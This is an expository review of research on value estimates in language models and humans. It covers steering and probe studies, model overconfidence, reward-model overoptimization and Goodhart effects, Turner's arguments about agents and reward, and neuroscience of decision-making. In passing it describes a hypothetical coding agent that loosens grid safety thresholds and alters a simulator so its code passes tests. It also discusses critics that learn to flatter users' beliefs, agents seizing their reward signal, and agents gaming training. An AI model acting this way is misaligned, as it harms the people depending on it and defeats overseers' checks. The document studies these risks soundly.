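Steering with a positive α made the model predict success more often, backtrack less and write code with fewer comments. A negative α reversed all three effects. When the question was whether the answer was incorrect rather than correct, positive steering made "yes" less likely, so it did not merely make the model more likely to agree. This is good evidence that the model uses the signal to determine whether to continue or change course.

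Jiang and colleagues' results are weaker evidence that the signal accurately estimates value. For the math problems, they compared the signal with the model's stated confidence and backtracking, not with its measured chance of success. In code, the signal was higher for correct programs than for programs with bugs, but shortening all the variable names to single letters made a larger difference than the bugs did, even though it does not stop a program from working. The signal may therefore partly represent whether text looks like good work.

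In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues trained models to prefer an arbitrary word, such as "grapefruit", when choosing from a list. This raised the word's value even in ordinary sentences. When asked to use the word in the names of functions and variables, the models wrote shorter code with fewer comments, just as they did under positive steering. This change in confidence was mistaken, because a name does not make a program more likely to work. A robust value estimate should have stayed the same.

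Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, found a similar direction by a different method. They trained language models in a maze whose symbols had no emotional associations, then extracted one direction for rewarded paths and a nearly opposite one for punished paths. Outside the maze, steering the models along the punishment direction led to uncertainty, refusals and excessive backtracking. The same directions had these effects in models that had never been trained in the maze, so reinforcement learning seems to have used an existing signal. Han and colleagues call this signal functional welfare, meaning how well the system is doing relative to its goals, and do not claim that the models experience anything.

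### Emotion representations in Claude

The punishment direction in these models also resembled the directions for negative emotions. This recalls Sutskever's suggestion that emotions are part of the human value function. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026), from Anthropic, tested whether emotion representations affect a model's choices. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters who feel each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over the stories about it and subtracted the average for all emotions.

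They then asked the model to choose between pairs of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to defrauding elderly people, and converted its choices into Elo scores like those used to rate chess players. The more strongly an activity activated the "blissful" direction, the more the model tended to prefer it (a correlation of 0.71). For "hostile", the correlation was −0.74. Steering with "blissful" while the model read about an activity raised its score by 212 points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen an activity over some alternative half the time, it would now choose it about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and 15% with "hostile" steering.

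Emotion representations do influence how this model evaluates options, which is consistent with Sutskever's account. But a preference between described activities is not a forecast of how a task will turn out, and there is no return to check it against. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the representations follow whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, including other people's emotions. They found no lasting internal state that tracks how the assistant is doing, though the model can work this out by looking back at earlier parts of the conversation.

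### Whether correctness probes work on new tasks

A general sense of progress should carry over from one kind of task to another. Most tests of this use probes that predict whether the model's answer is correct, and these probes usually transfer only to similar tasks.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) found that probes trained on either of two math datasets worked well on the other, but that transfer from logic puzzles to math was unreliable. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results, so its weights form a direction. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes from different tasks had very different directions and relied on mostly different features, and that combining several probes did not produce reliable transfer. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) also found nearly orthogonal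 directions for different types of task, so a change along one direction barely affects another probe's score.

Orthogonal probes do not prove that a general signal is missing. Suppose that each probe's direction is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a task-specific part of length 3, all at right angles to one another. The cosine of the angle between two probes is then

1 / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

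so they look almost unrelated although both contain the shared part. A probe trained on one task has no reason to separate the two parts, because both help it there. Jiang and colleagues built their axis from a contrast designed to represent progress in general, which may be why it had consistent effects in both math and coding.

Transfer also depends on the model. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes on three datasets and tested each on the other two. The Llama model's probes beat the strategy of always guessing the more common outcome by 18.9 points on their own datasets and by 15.2 points on the others. The Gemma and Qwen models' probes each did worse than that strategy, on average, on the other datasets.

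Some probe failures may come from how researchers decide which answers are correct. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026), probes did well on familiar data but largely failed elsewhere. For long answers, probes trained on scores from AlignScore, an automatic measure of factual agreement, fell to nearly chance level on new data. The results looked substantially better when another language model judged the answers in both training and testing.

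Better training can also improve transfer. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) balanced the training labels so that probes could not succeed by detecting other features of the answers. These probes transferred better in five of six cases, though they also read a different token, which may explain part of the gain. *How Well Do Pre-Generation Answer Error Probes Transfer?* (2026) trained probes to predict errors before Gemma-3-4B began to answer. Using only 250 of the 2,560 activations raised the AUC on held-out data by 0.06 for medical questions, to 0.69, and by 0.04 for reading comprehension, to 0.81. This fits the finding by Xu and colleagues that few units are needed, and suggests that including many of the others makes a probe more likely to fit details of its training data.

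### What models say about their chances

A model might also express its value estimate in words. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to read partial solutions by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B-Base, and predict whether that model would succeed. GPT-5's mean squared error was 0.164, or 0.129 when the prompt included the smaller model's size and average success rate. Their trained critic, GenAC, had errors of 0.058 and 0.051. Taking the square root of each model's lower figure gives a typical error of about 0.36 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GenAC.

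In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting them. Every model was overconfident. Most predicted better than chance which tasks they could solve, but more capable models were not generally better at this, except within the Claude family.

Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models 499 longer tasks, each requiring a fix to a real software project, and asked for a new forecast after every action. Only four of the ten models separated successes from failures significantly better in their forecast after finishing than in their first, although the researchers had expected forecasts to improve as the models learned more about each task. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they would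 solve, which at first made the forecasts more informative, but it also rose more slowly on tasks they would fail. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 harder software tasks. A separate copy of each model inspected the unfinished work at three points and the proposed solution at the end.

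| Model | Actual success | Forecast at 25% | Forecast at 50% | Forecast at 75% | Forecast for finished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Here confidence fell during the work, unlike in the Sonnet models, possibly because Kaddour and colleagues told the inspecting copy to look for signs of confusion. The falling forecasts were often closer to the true average, but they were little help in predicting which attempts would fail. Claude's forecasts even fell slightly more on successful attempts than on failed ones.

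For all three models, forecasts made before the work began separated successes from failures slightly better than forecasts made after seeing the finished work, though 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution distracts the model from the task's difficulty. Asking the copy to find bugs before giving its forecast reduced overconfidence. This also seemed to help Claude's and Gemini's forecasts separate successes from failures, but it just lowered all of GPT's forecasts by about the same amount.

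All these models are now about a year old or older, and Barkan and colleagues noted that later ones could improve rapidly. The errors matter because stated forecasts appear to guide decisions. In another of their experiments, models could accept or decline each of nine successive programming contracts, which paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The models' choices were close to rational given their own forecasts, but the forecasts were too high. For example, a contract with a forecast 77% chance of success would earn 54 cents on average, but if the true chance is 22%, it loses 56 cents on average. After some failures, the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 accepted fewer contracts and earned much more, although they became only slightly better at telling which contracts they could fulfil.

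## Whether an agent's values must withstand its own planning

An agent that compares thousands of plans and carries out the one it rates highest tends to pick a plan it overrates. This is a worse problem than a language model overrating its chances on one contract, which costs it a dollar. Some alignment researchers conclude that a capable agent's value function would have to score every plan the agent could think of without serious error, which nobody knows how to achieve. Others think that a well-designed agent would not choose its plans this way.

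### Picking the plan with the highest score

Suppose an agent scores 1,000 plans and picks the one with the highest score. Each score is U = W + X, where W is the plan's true value and X is the error. If W and X are independent standard normal variables, the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The highest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the chosen plan scores 3.24 × √2 = 4.58 on average. Half of that is error, so the plan's true value averages 2.29. An agent that scored plans without error would pick one worth 3.24 on average.

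This is the same maximization bias that Q-learning agents have, but over plans instead of actions. The table shows how the bias changes with the number of plans and the size of the errors.

| Plans compared | Winner's score, errors as large as differences in worth | True worth | Winner's score, errors three times as large | True worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.64 | 0.82 | 3.68 | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 10.25 | 1.02 |
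| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 15.38 | 1.54 |

More search makes the overestimate larger, but it also finds better plans. With errors like these, the plan the agent chooses will do worse than it estimated, but still better than the plan it would have chosen without searching.

An agent that knows how large its errors tend to be can correct for them. If one plan scores 3 with an error of standard deviation 1, its expected value is 1.5. If another scores 4 with an error of standard deviation 3, its expected value is 0.4, so the agent should choose the first. But this correction requires the agent to know where its estimates are unreliable. If it is overconfident about some plans, a wide search will find them.

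### When large errors are not rare enough

Extreme errors are very rare when errors are normally distributed. Suppose instead that the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The highest-scoring of 1,000 plans then typically scores about 38, but its true worth averages about 0.08. With a million plans, the top score is typically about 1,200 and the plan's true worth averages about 0.003. The search picks the plan with the largest error, and searching longer makes the choice worse.

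*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If such an error is independent of true worth and has a sufficiently heavier tail than true worth does, then plans selected for ever higher scores end up no better on average than plans picked without looking at the score. If the error is still independent but sufficiently light-tailed, and true worth has no upper bound, selecting for higher scores raises true worth without limit.

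Developers who train language models on a reward model usually add a penalty for moving away from the original model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two. This penalty doesn't rule out the heavy-tailed failure. In the example above, an error larger than 10,000 has a probability of one in 100 million. A policy that produces such an error once in every 1,000 answers raises its average score by at least 10, at a KL divergence of only about 0.01. If it instead produces an error larger than a million once in every 100,000 answers, it gains at least as much at a divergence of about 0.00015. Kwa and colleagues show that, when errors are heavy-tailed, some policies combine an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence. They do not show that training would find such a policy, and they note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

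Kwa and colleagues tested whether errors are light-tailed in practice by examining two open reward models. The scores mostly appeared normally distributed, although one model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They also ran an optimizer that searches for text with an extreme score. A model that produced the best text it found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13, because the text is so improbable, and would gain only about 0.02 in average reward. These results suggest that the errors are light-tailed, but Kwa and colleagues add that errors in real reward models are probably not independent of true worth.

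Even a bounded score can fail without independence. Many value functions estimate a probability of success, so no error can exceed 1. Suppose the best ordinary plans succeed 90% of the time and score 0.9, while one plan in 10,000 scores 1 but always fails. If an agent compares 100 plans, there is about a 1% chance that they include such a plan, but if it compares 100,000, it will almost certainly find one and pick it.

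### Over-optimized reward models

The classic measurements come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges and trained smaller proxy models on its labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score. One method was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n, which samples n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

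best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β·log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Both curves rise, peak and fall. For illustration, let α be 1 and β be 0.25. Best-of-n then peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to about 150 answers, with a gain of 1. With 22,000 answers, d is 3 and the gain has dropped to 0.75, even though the proxy's score is higher than ever. The coefficients changed smoothly with the size of the proxy. In their reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty brought no measurable improvement in the gold score reached at a given divergence.

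Later work found the same pattern in methods that train directly on human preferences without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4's judgments as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted well. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well, so the exact form is uncertain. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), over-optimization persists in all the main ways of using preference data.

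The 2022 curves left open how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit from a simple model in which the true rewards of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons in the data, K the KL divergence allowed and p the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt, then

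gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

With p at 1% and 300,000 comparisons, the data limit the gain to 4.2σ. Ten times as much data raises the limit to only 4.7σ. Increasing K much beyond log(pM) can't help and may lead to over-optimization.

The researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then trained much smaller proxies on those labels. They then picked the best of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) fitted the highest gold score closely (R² = 0.992), while a straight line in M fitted poorly (0.571). A straight line in log M fitted nearly as well as the square root (0.990), so the evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for the square root.

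An agent that acts on an inflated value estimate can correct it from the returns it then observes, whereas a reward model's error remains until someone collects new labels. But this doesn't help an agent that carries out a plan only once. A value function that predicts a reward model's scores also inherits that model's errors and adds its own. The robot policies that exploited image-based critics are more relevant evidence, but none of these reward-model studies measured true returns as an agent used a learned value function to compare more and more plans.

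### From disappointment to catastrophe

A plan that turns out to be worth 2.3 instead of the expected 4.6 is disappointing but not catastrophic. *Catastrophic Goodhart* is also milder than its name suggests, since the agent does only as badly as if it had not optimized at all. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes such failures from catastrophes using two reference points. The first is the value of the future if nobody deploys the agent. The second, usually far lower, is the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase leaves the value slightly below the first point. A catastrophe lowers it a large part of the way to the second, undoing much of what people have built.

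*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, argues that a capable agent maximizing a fixed, outcome-based score tends to cause such a catastrophe. Random behaviour is usually harmless, because causing great harm takes skill. The paper's example is a coding agent that runs an energy grid and has to reduce the number of outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests.

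Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about people's preferences a safe score must contain:

bits ≥ (1 / attainability) × D

Attainability is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. D is a KL divergence that grows as the safety threshold rises above the value from maximizing an unrelated score. If the threshold is 0.5 and maximizing the unrelated score yields a value of about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. With an attainability of one in a million, a safe score then needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two answers supplies at most one bit, so 300,000 comparisons would not be enough.

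But 2.3 million bits is less than 300 kilobytes, and language models train on text that contains far more information than that, some of it about what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect much larger requirements, because describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe score might need millions or billions of fallback outcomes. The theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. An extended version lets this knowledge carry over, but only within fixed groups of outcomes. Real value networks generalize more broadly than that, if imperfectly. The argument therefore shows what happens when generalization is very limited, but it doesn't establish how limited generalization will be.

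Another theorem shows that a suitably limited agent can use an imperfect score to do better than an agent with no information. This matches the rising part of the curves for reward models.

### Values that guide planning without being its target

All of these results concern a system that favours whatever scores highest. In 2022 the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that designers should not build agents with this motivation, and that people do not have it either. Turner imagines a mother who wants her child to work hard at school. She could make the child care about doing whatever she would judge to be hard work, or about working hard. At first both versions of the child behave alike. Now suppose the mother has a crush on the gym teacher, which makes her rate plans involving the teacher too highly. The child who cares about her judgment starts spending time near the teacher and, as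 it becomes more intelligent, finds ever stranger ways to get a high rating, while the child who cares about working hard has no reason to look for such ways.

Turner sees a problem with agents whose main goal is a high grade for their plans, but not with grading plans as such. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun is grading plans, but wants a fun day rather than a high grade. Turner was about 95% confident that nobody would train a grader able to withstand an agent of comparable intelligence.

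Turner describes a value as a collection of learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. A person who likes candy might reach for it when they see it, plan to get some when they're hungry, and salivate when they hear the word. They would still like candy if they didn't salivate at the word. These influences steer the person's thinking, including which plans come to mind and which they drop early. There may be no quantity in the person's brain that one could maximize to get a life with lots of candy.

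An agent that understands its own thinking can also avoid lines of thought that would mislead it. For example, an agent that wants diamonds can predict that imagining in detail a superintelligence trying to persuade it would lead it to overrate a worthless plan. It would then get fewer diamonds, so it avoids imagining this. The agent will still misjudge some plans by accident, but it doesn't search for plans that it would misjudge.

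The numbers for normal errors partly support this. An agent that compares five plans overrates the winner by 0.8 on average, while one that compares a million overrates it by 3.4. But an agent that tries five changes to its plan, keeps the best and repeats this 200 times has compared 1,000 plans in total. The diamond-making agent Turner sketches improves its plan in much this way, so its protection would have to come from the plans it thinks of and its ability to notice errors.

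Critics reply that the problem moves into training. If people mistakenly reward an agent for showing them pictures of diamonds, it may come to value pictures, and if they reward it for making pretty, transparent stones, it may later fill the universe with quartz. It would pursue these goals with all its intelligence and without fooling itself, and would regard what its designers call an exploit as a clever solution. Critics also doubt that such an agent could avoid testing the limits of its concepts. If allowing impurities saved energy, it would have to decide how impure a diamond can be, and the energy saved would always give it a reason to stretch the definition.

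An agent that reflects on its plans has a reason to avoid those it would later regret, but not those that only its designers would regret. Turner accepts that a superintelligent agent with badly wrong values would be deadly, but argues that values need not be exact. For example, a person who prefers pink diamonds and one who prefers white diamonds would both make diamonds. If this is right, people have the difficult task of rewarding the agent carefully in the situations that arise in training, but not the much harder one of devising a score that is correct for every plan it could imagine.

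### Reward as a target

Turner makes a similar argument about reward. In reinforcement learning, reward changes the agent's weights so that certain behaviour becomes more likely, but it doesn't follow that the agent wants reward. An agent that has never tampered with its reward signal has never received reward for doing so. The CoinRun agents are a simple example of how what an agent pursues can differ from what was rewarded, because they pursued the end of the level instead of the coin.

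This description fits methods like PPO, in which reward adjusts a policy, but future training may work differently. In a model-based agent, one part predicts what will happen, a critic predicts the reward, and the agent chooses the option the critic rates highest. *What Values May an AI Learn?*, part of an online introduction to AI alignment, uses the example of a model-based chatbot. In this example, people reward answers that seem harmless, helpful and honest, and the critic has access to the system's internal predictions.

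Such a critic might learn to lower its rating when an answer conflicts with what the system believes, or when it conflicts with what the system thinks the user believes. The two rules are about equally simple, but if users are wrong about one answer in 20, only the second rule predicts the reward correctly in those cases. Training would therefore favour telling users what they already think is true. More generally, it favours critics that predict the mistakes of the people giving rewards, and it might produce one that values the reward itself. An agent with that critic might seize control of its reward signal if it became powerful enough.

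Whether an agent plans to tamper with its reward signal depends on how its critic generalizes. As long as tampering is impossible, a critic that values reward and one that values whatever earns the reward make nearly the same predictions, so training data can't distinguish them. CoinRun has the same problem. Two possible precautions are to keep the system from learning about its own training and to stop training the critic before it comes to value reward directly.

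An agent could also pursue reward without valuing it. If it understood its training, it might seek high scores so that training would change it less or end sooner. It would then behave like a reward maximizer during training, whatever it wanted afterwards.

### Whether agents maximize an internal score

Part of the disagreement is about words. In one sense, every agent does whatever some part of it rates highest at that moment. A person visits a sick friend because it seems like the best thing to do. Only someone whose goal is the rating itself, like a hedonist who plans every day around feeling good, has a reason to corrupt the rating.

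Gillen argues in *Jeremy Gillen's Shortform* that long-term work pushes goals that depend on context to merge or disappear. For example, a person who ignores free money on Tuesdays will be annoyed on Wednesday and try to change. This pressure would work against the loose collection of influences that Turner describes, though Gillen grants that the pressure varies in strength and that inconsistencies may be hard to remove. Even if an agent's goals merged, it might act as if it were maximizing something without containing a separate score that its planning could exploit.

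Current agents differ widely in how much their planning tests their value estimates. Q-learning agents choose the action with the highest estimated value, but only from a short, fixed list, while KataGo's search compares thousands of positions. PPO policies choose actions without using their critics, and the CoinRun agents ran past the spot that their critic rated highest.

Language models mostly resemble PPO policies in that they choose each token directly, without comparing scored plans. *What Values May an AI Learn?* notes that they have no separate parts for acting, predicting and evaluating. The value signal in Qwen3-8B, which affects whether the model continues or backtracks, resembles the kind of influence Turner describes. But training the model to prefer an arbitrary word distorted that signal, so such an influence can mislead an agent even when the agent is not trying to fool itself.

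Flawed scores can also do harm when the agent does no planning. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, ordinary reinforcement learning updates trained the policy to exploit the proxy's errors. With best-of-n, the model only writes answers, and the system around it returns the one with the highest score. Over-optimization affects such a system whatever the model's goals are, but its developers know how many answers it compares and can reduce that number.

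## How robust human value judgments are

Sutskever gives two main examples to support the claim that people have a robust value function. The first is a man who lost his emotions and could no longer make decisions, which bears on whether emotions supply human values. The second is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours, which bears on whether good values explain why people learn so fast.

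### The patient who could not decide

Sutskever told Patel that the man had suffered a stroke or an accident, but didn't name him. The man was most likely a patient whom Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described in 1985 under the initials EVR, and whom Damasio later called "Elliot" in *Descartes' Error* (1994).

Elliot was a successful businessman when he developed a brain tumour, which grew to the size of a small orange and pressed on both frontal lobes from below. According to *Human lesion studies of ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Schneider and Koenigs, 2017), he was 35 when surgeons removed the tumour and the tissue it had damaged. Most of the loss was in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, and it was greater on the right side. The areas that control movement and language were intact.

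Elliot's IQ was in the superior range, and he did well on tests of memory and attention, including a card-sorting test that most patients with frontal damage fail. He could also think of sensible ways out of awkward social situations and predict their consequences. But after one session of these tests, he told the researchers, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

| Sutskever's retelling | What the sources describe |
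|---|---|
| A stroke or an accident | A tumour and the operation to remove it |
| No emotion at all | Very muted emotion, with rare and brief anger |
| Articulate and fine on tests | The same, with many scores above average |
| Hours to choose socks | Hours to choose a restaurant |
| Very bad financial decisions | All his savings lost in a business that went bankrupt |

The restaurant story comes from the 1985 report, which *Economic and social values in the brain* (Messimeris, Levy and Le Bouc, 2023) quotes at length. EVR would discuss each restaurant's menu, seating and management, drive to each one to see how busy it was, and still not decide. Another of Damasio's patients with similar damage spent half an hour comparing two dates for an appointment, then immediately accepted the one Damasio picked.

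Damasio suspected that Elliot's lack of feeling kept him from giving different values to different options. If a person values three restaurants at 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4, the choice is easy. If all three seem worth about 0.5, more facts about the menus won't help. Damasio's idea explains Elliot's indecision better than it explains his bankruptcy. Elliot ignored repeated warnings about a disreputable business partner, which looks more like ranking the options wrongly than failing to rank them.

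He was also an extreme case. Damasio found flat emotion together with poor decisions in all 12 patients with this type of damage, but later studies were less consistent. In one that Schneider and Koenigs review, patients had normal emotional responses when researchers induced different moods. Messimeris and colleagues conclude that such patients can usually still make decisions readily. Their preferences vary more from one occasion to the next, but a patient who prefers A to B and B to C usually also prefers A to C. The damage can even make decisions more rational. *Reduced decision bias and more rational decision making following ventromedial prefrontal cortex damage* (2021) found this in a study of 16 patients with damage on one side and one patient with damage on both.

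### Somatic markers and the gambling task

Damasio explains these cases with the somatic marker hypothesis. When people consider an option, their bodies react in ways that reflect how similar options turned out before. The resulting good or bad feelings draw them toward some options and away from others, so they can discard most options before weighing the rest in detail. The reaction can be unconscious, and the brain can also simulate it without involving the body, which Damasio calls the "as-if" loop. In AI terms, a somatic marker is a learned value that narrows a search, much as AlphaZero's network steers the program away from moves that look bad.

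Damasio's group at the University of Iowa developed the Iowa Gambling Task to test decisions of this kind. A player gets $2,000 in play money and chooses 100 cards, one at a time, from four decks. Every card pays something, but some also carry a penalty. *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 2005) gives the payoffs, and *Is deck B a disadvantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* (2007) adds how often each deck has a penalty.

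| Deck | Gain per card | Cards with a penalty, out of ten | Total penalty per ten cards | Net result per ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | 5 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | 1 | $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | 5 | $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | 1 | $250 | +$250 |

The players don't know any of this. They have to discover that the decks with the smaller gains are better in the long run.

*The somatic marker hypothesis* (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006) reviews the results. In the first study, 44 healthy people gradually moved to the good decks, while six patients with ventromedial damage kept preferring the bad ones. EVR took the test several times and never learned. A second study measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating. Both groups reacted to wins and losses, but only the healthy players began to react before choosing a card, and more strongly when the card came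 from a bad deck.

In a third study, the Iowa group interrupted the game to ask ten healthy players and six patients what they thought was going on. The healthy players appeared to react to the bad decks and avoid them before they could say which decks were bad. Three of the six patients worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing badly. These results seemed to show that knowledge isn't enough to make good decisions, and that an emotional signal is needed.

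### Objections and replies

In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) doubted that healthy players know so little. The Iowa group had asked only what players knew and felt about the game. Maia and McClelland asked 20 students to rate each deck, estimate its average result and name the deck they would choose if they could keep only one. When first asked, after 20 cards, most students could identify a deck that had done well so far. Almost everyone who chose well could also give figures that justified the choice. The students' answers were better than their choices, perhaps because they were still exploring the other decks.

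Bechara and colleagues replied that, under their hypothesis, emotional signals help people decide even if they are conscious of the signals or know the odds. They also pointed out that the main evidence came from the patients, not from healthy players. Dunn and colleagues consider the first point a retreat from the group's earlier emphasis on unconscious signals, and think it makes the hypothesis harder to distinguish from other accounts of decision-making.

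The skin reactions are also ambiguous. The bad decks have larger gains and penalties, so players might be reacting to the size of the stakes. When other researchers changed the game so that the good decks had the larger stakes, players reacted more strongly before choosing from the good decks, and still chose them. The Iowa group answered that a somatic marker can also be positive. But then a strong reaction can mean either "take this" or "avoid this", and the player needs another signal to know which. Dunn and colleagues also discuss a study of 96 students in which only the best-performing third reacted more strongly before bad choices. The middle third learned the game without this difference.

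Maia and McClelland's most interesting objection is about the order of the cards. The first nine cards in one of the bad decks each pay $100 with no penalty, and the next costs $1,250. A player first learns that the deck is excellent and then has to unlearn it. Patients with ventromedial damage often have trouble when a good option turns bad, even in much simpler tasks. Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah shuffled the cards so that the bad decks didn't look good at first, and the patients then did about as well as healthy people.

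Bechara and colleagues argued that giving up a formerly good option requires a "stop" signal, which is itself a somatic marker. They also reported that patients leave a bad deck after a loss, but return to it sooner and more often than healthy people. Maia and McClelland (2005) responded that the damaged region has direct connections to the striatum, a deeper brain area that helps select actions, so the signal need not pass through the body. The damage typically covers several of nearly a dozen distinct areas, and one area may produce bodily reactions while another updates values. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) also rejects the idea that the signal travels through the body.

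The shuffled game is hard to reconcile with the strong version of the hypothesis, since patients without somatic markers should have failed it too. It fits a narrower claim, that the ventromedial cortex updates values when circumstances change. Messimeris and colleagues find this claim well supported. Damage to this region consistently makes it harder to adjust when good and bad options are switched, while learning which option is good often stays normal at first. For Sutskever's argument, the patients are therefore better evidence that people need a working system for updating values than that emotions provide it.

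Healthy players also misjudge value. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (2022) found that the students in that study were guided largely by how often a deck won, not by its long-run total. Deck B, for example, wins on nine cards out of ten but loses money overall. Simple arithmetic would correct this mistake, which makes it different from that of a Go program that falls for a trap beginners can see.

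### Prediction errors in dopamine neurons

Evidence about how brains learn values comes mostly from animals, and especially from neurons that release the chemical dopamine. In *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997), Schultz, Dayan and Montague compared recordings from monkeys with the error used in bootstrapping:

δ = r + γ·V(next state) − V(current state)

Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and juice worth 1 always follows. For simplicity, let γ be 1. Before the monkey has learned anything, it doesn't expect the juice, so δ is 1 when the juice arrives. Once the monkey has learned that juice follows the light, the light raises the expected value from 0 to 1, so δ is 1 at the light. When the juice arrives, δ is 1 − 1 = 0. If the juice doesn't come, δ is 0 − 1 = −1. The dopamine neurons followed this pattern. They first fired at the juice, later fired at the light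 instead, and fired below their normal rate when the expected juice didn't arrive.

Dopamine activity could match prediction errors without causing learning, so Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues tested for a causal role in *A causal link between prediction errors, dopamine neurons and learning* (2013). They used an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that one signal predicts sugar, it learns little about a second signal that appears alongside the first, because the sugar is no longer a surprise. When the researchers artificially activated the rats' dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, mimicking a prediction error, the rats did learn about the second signal.

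Dopamine neurons differ in how they respond to the same reward, whereas the simplest version of this theory has one value for each situation. *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning* (Dabney, Kurth-Nelson et al., 2020) analysed recordings from mice given rewards of varying size. A medium reward made some neurons fire more and others less, as if the neurons used different predictions, some below the reward's actual size and some above it.

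This can happen if neurons weigh good and bad surprises differently. Suppose a reward is 10 or 0 with equal probability. A unit that learns equally from both kinds of surprise settles at the average, 5. For one that learns three times as much from good surprises, the pushes up and down balance when

3 × (10 − V) = V

so V is 7.5. One that learns three times as much from bad surprises settles at 2.5. If the reward were always 5, all three would settle at 5. Together, the units can therefore distinguish a gamble from a sure thing, which an average can't do. Dabney and colleagues were able to reconstruct the approximate spread of rewards from the neurons' activity.

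A single discount factor can give a small, early reward the same value as a larger, later one. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, a reward of 1 after ten steps and a reward of 2.87 after twenty steps are both worth 0.35. With a factor of 0.99, they are worth 0.90 and 2.35. *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain* (Masset, Tano and colleagues, 2025) found that dopamine neurons in mice also differ in how much they discount future rewards. A neuron's discount in one task was correlated with its discount in another, so it seems to be a lasting property of the cell.

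Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025) combined the two ideas in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*. They could use less than half a second of dopamine neuron activity after a signal to estimate how much reward the mouse expected and when it expected it. The estimated times matched when the mice began to prepare for the reward.

Such a map could make values more robust to a change in the animal's needs. An animal that must find at least 8 units of food to survive the night should take the gamble on 10 or 0, while one that needs only 4 should take the certain 5. Both options average 5, so an agent that stored only the average would have to learn again whenever its needs changed. Sousa and colleagues showed this kind of benefit in a foraging simulation. But a map learned from experience can still be wrong in an unfamiliar place, and none of these three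 studies tested whether the neurons' predictions stay accurate there. All three also used mice, so they don't explain why people might generalize better than other animals or machines.

### Addiction and appetite

Sutskever makes an exception for addiction, and prediction errors suggest why it might be one. Cocaine and some other drugs raise dopamine directly, whatever the brain had predicted. In *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, Redish (2004) models this by adding a boost D that learning can't cancel. Slightly simplified, the error becomes

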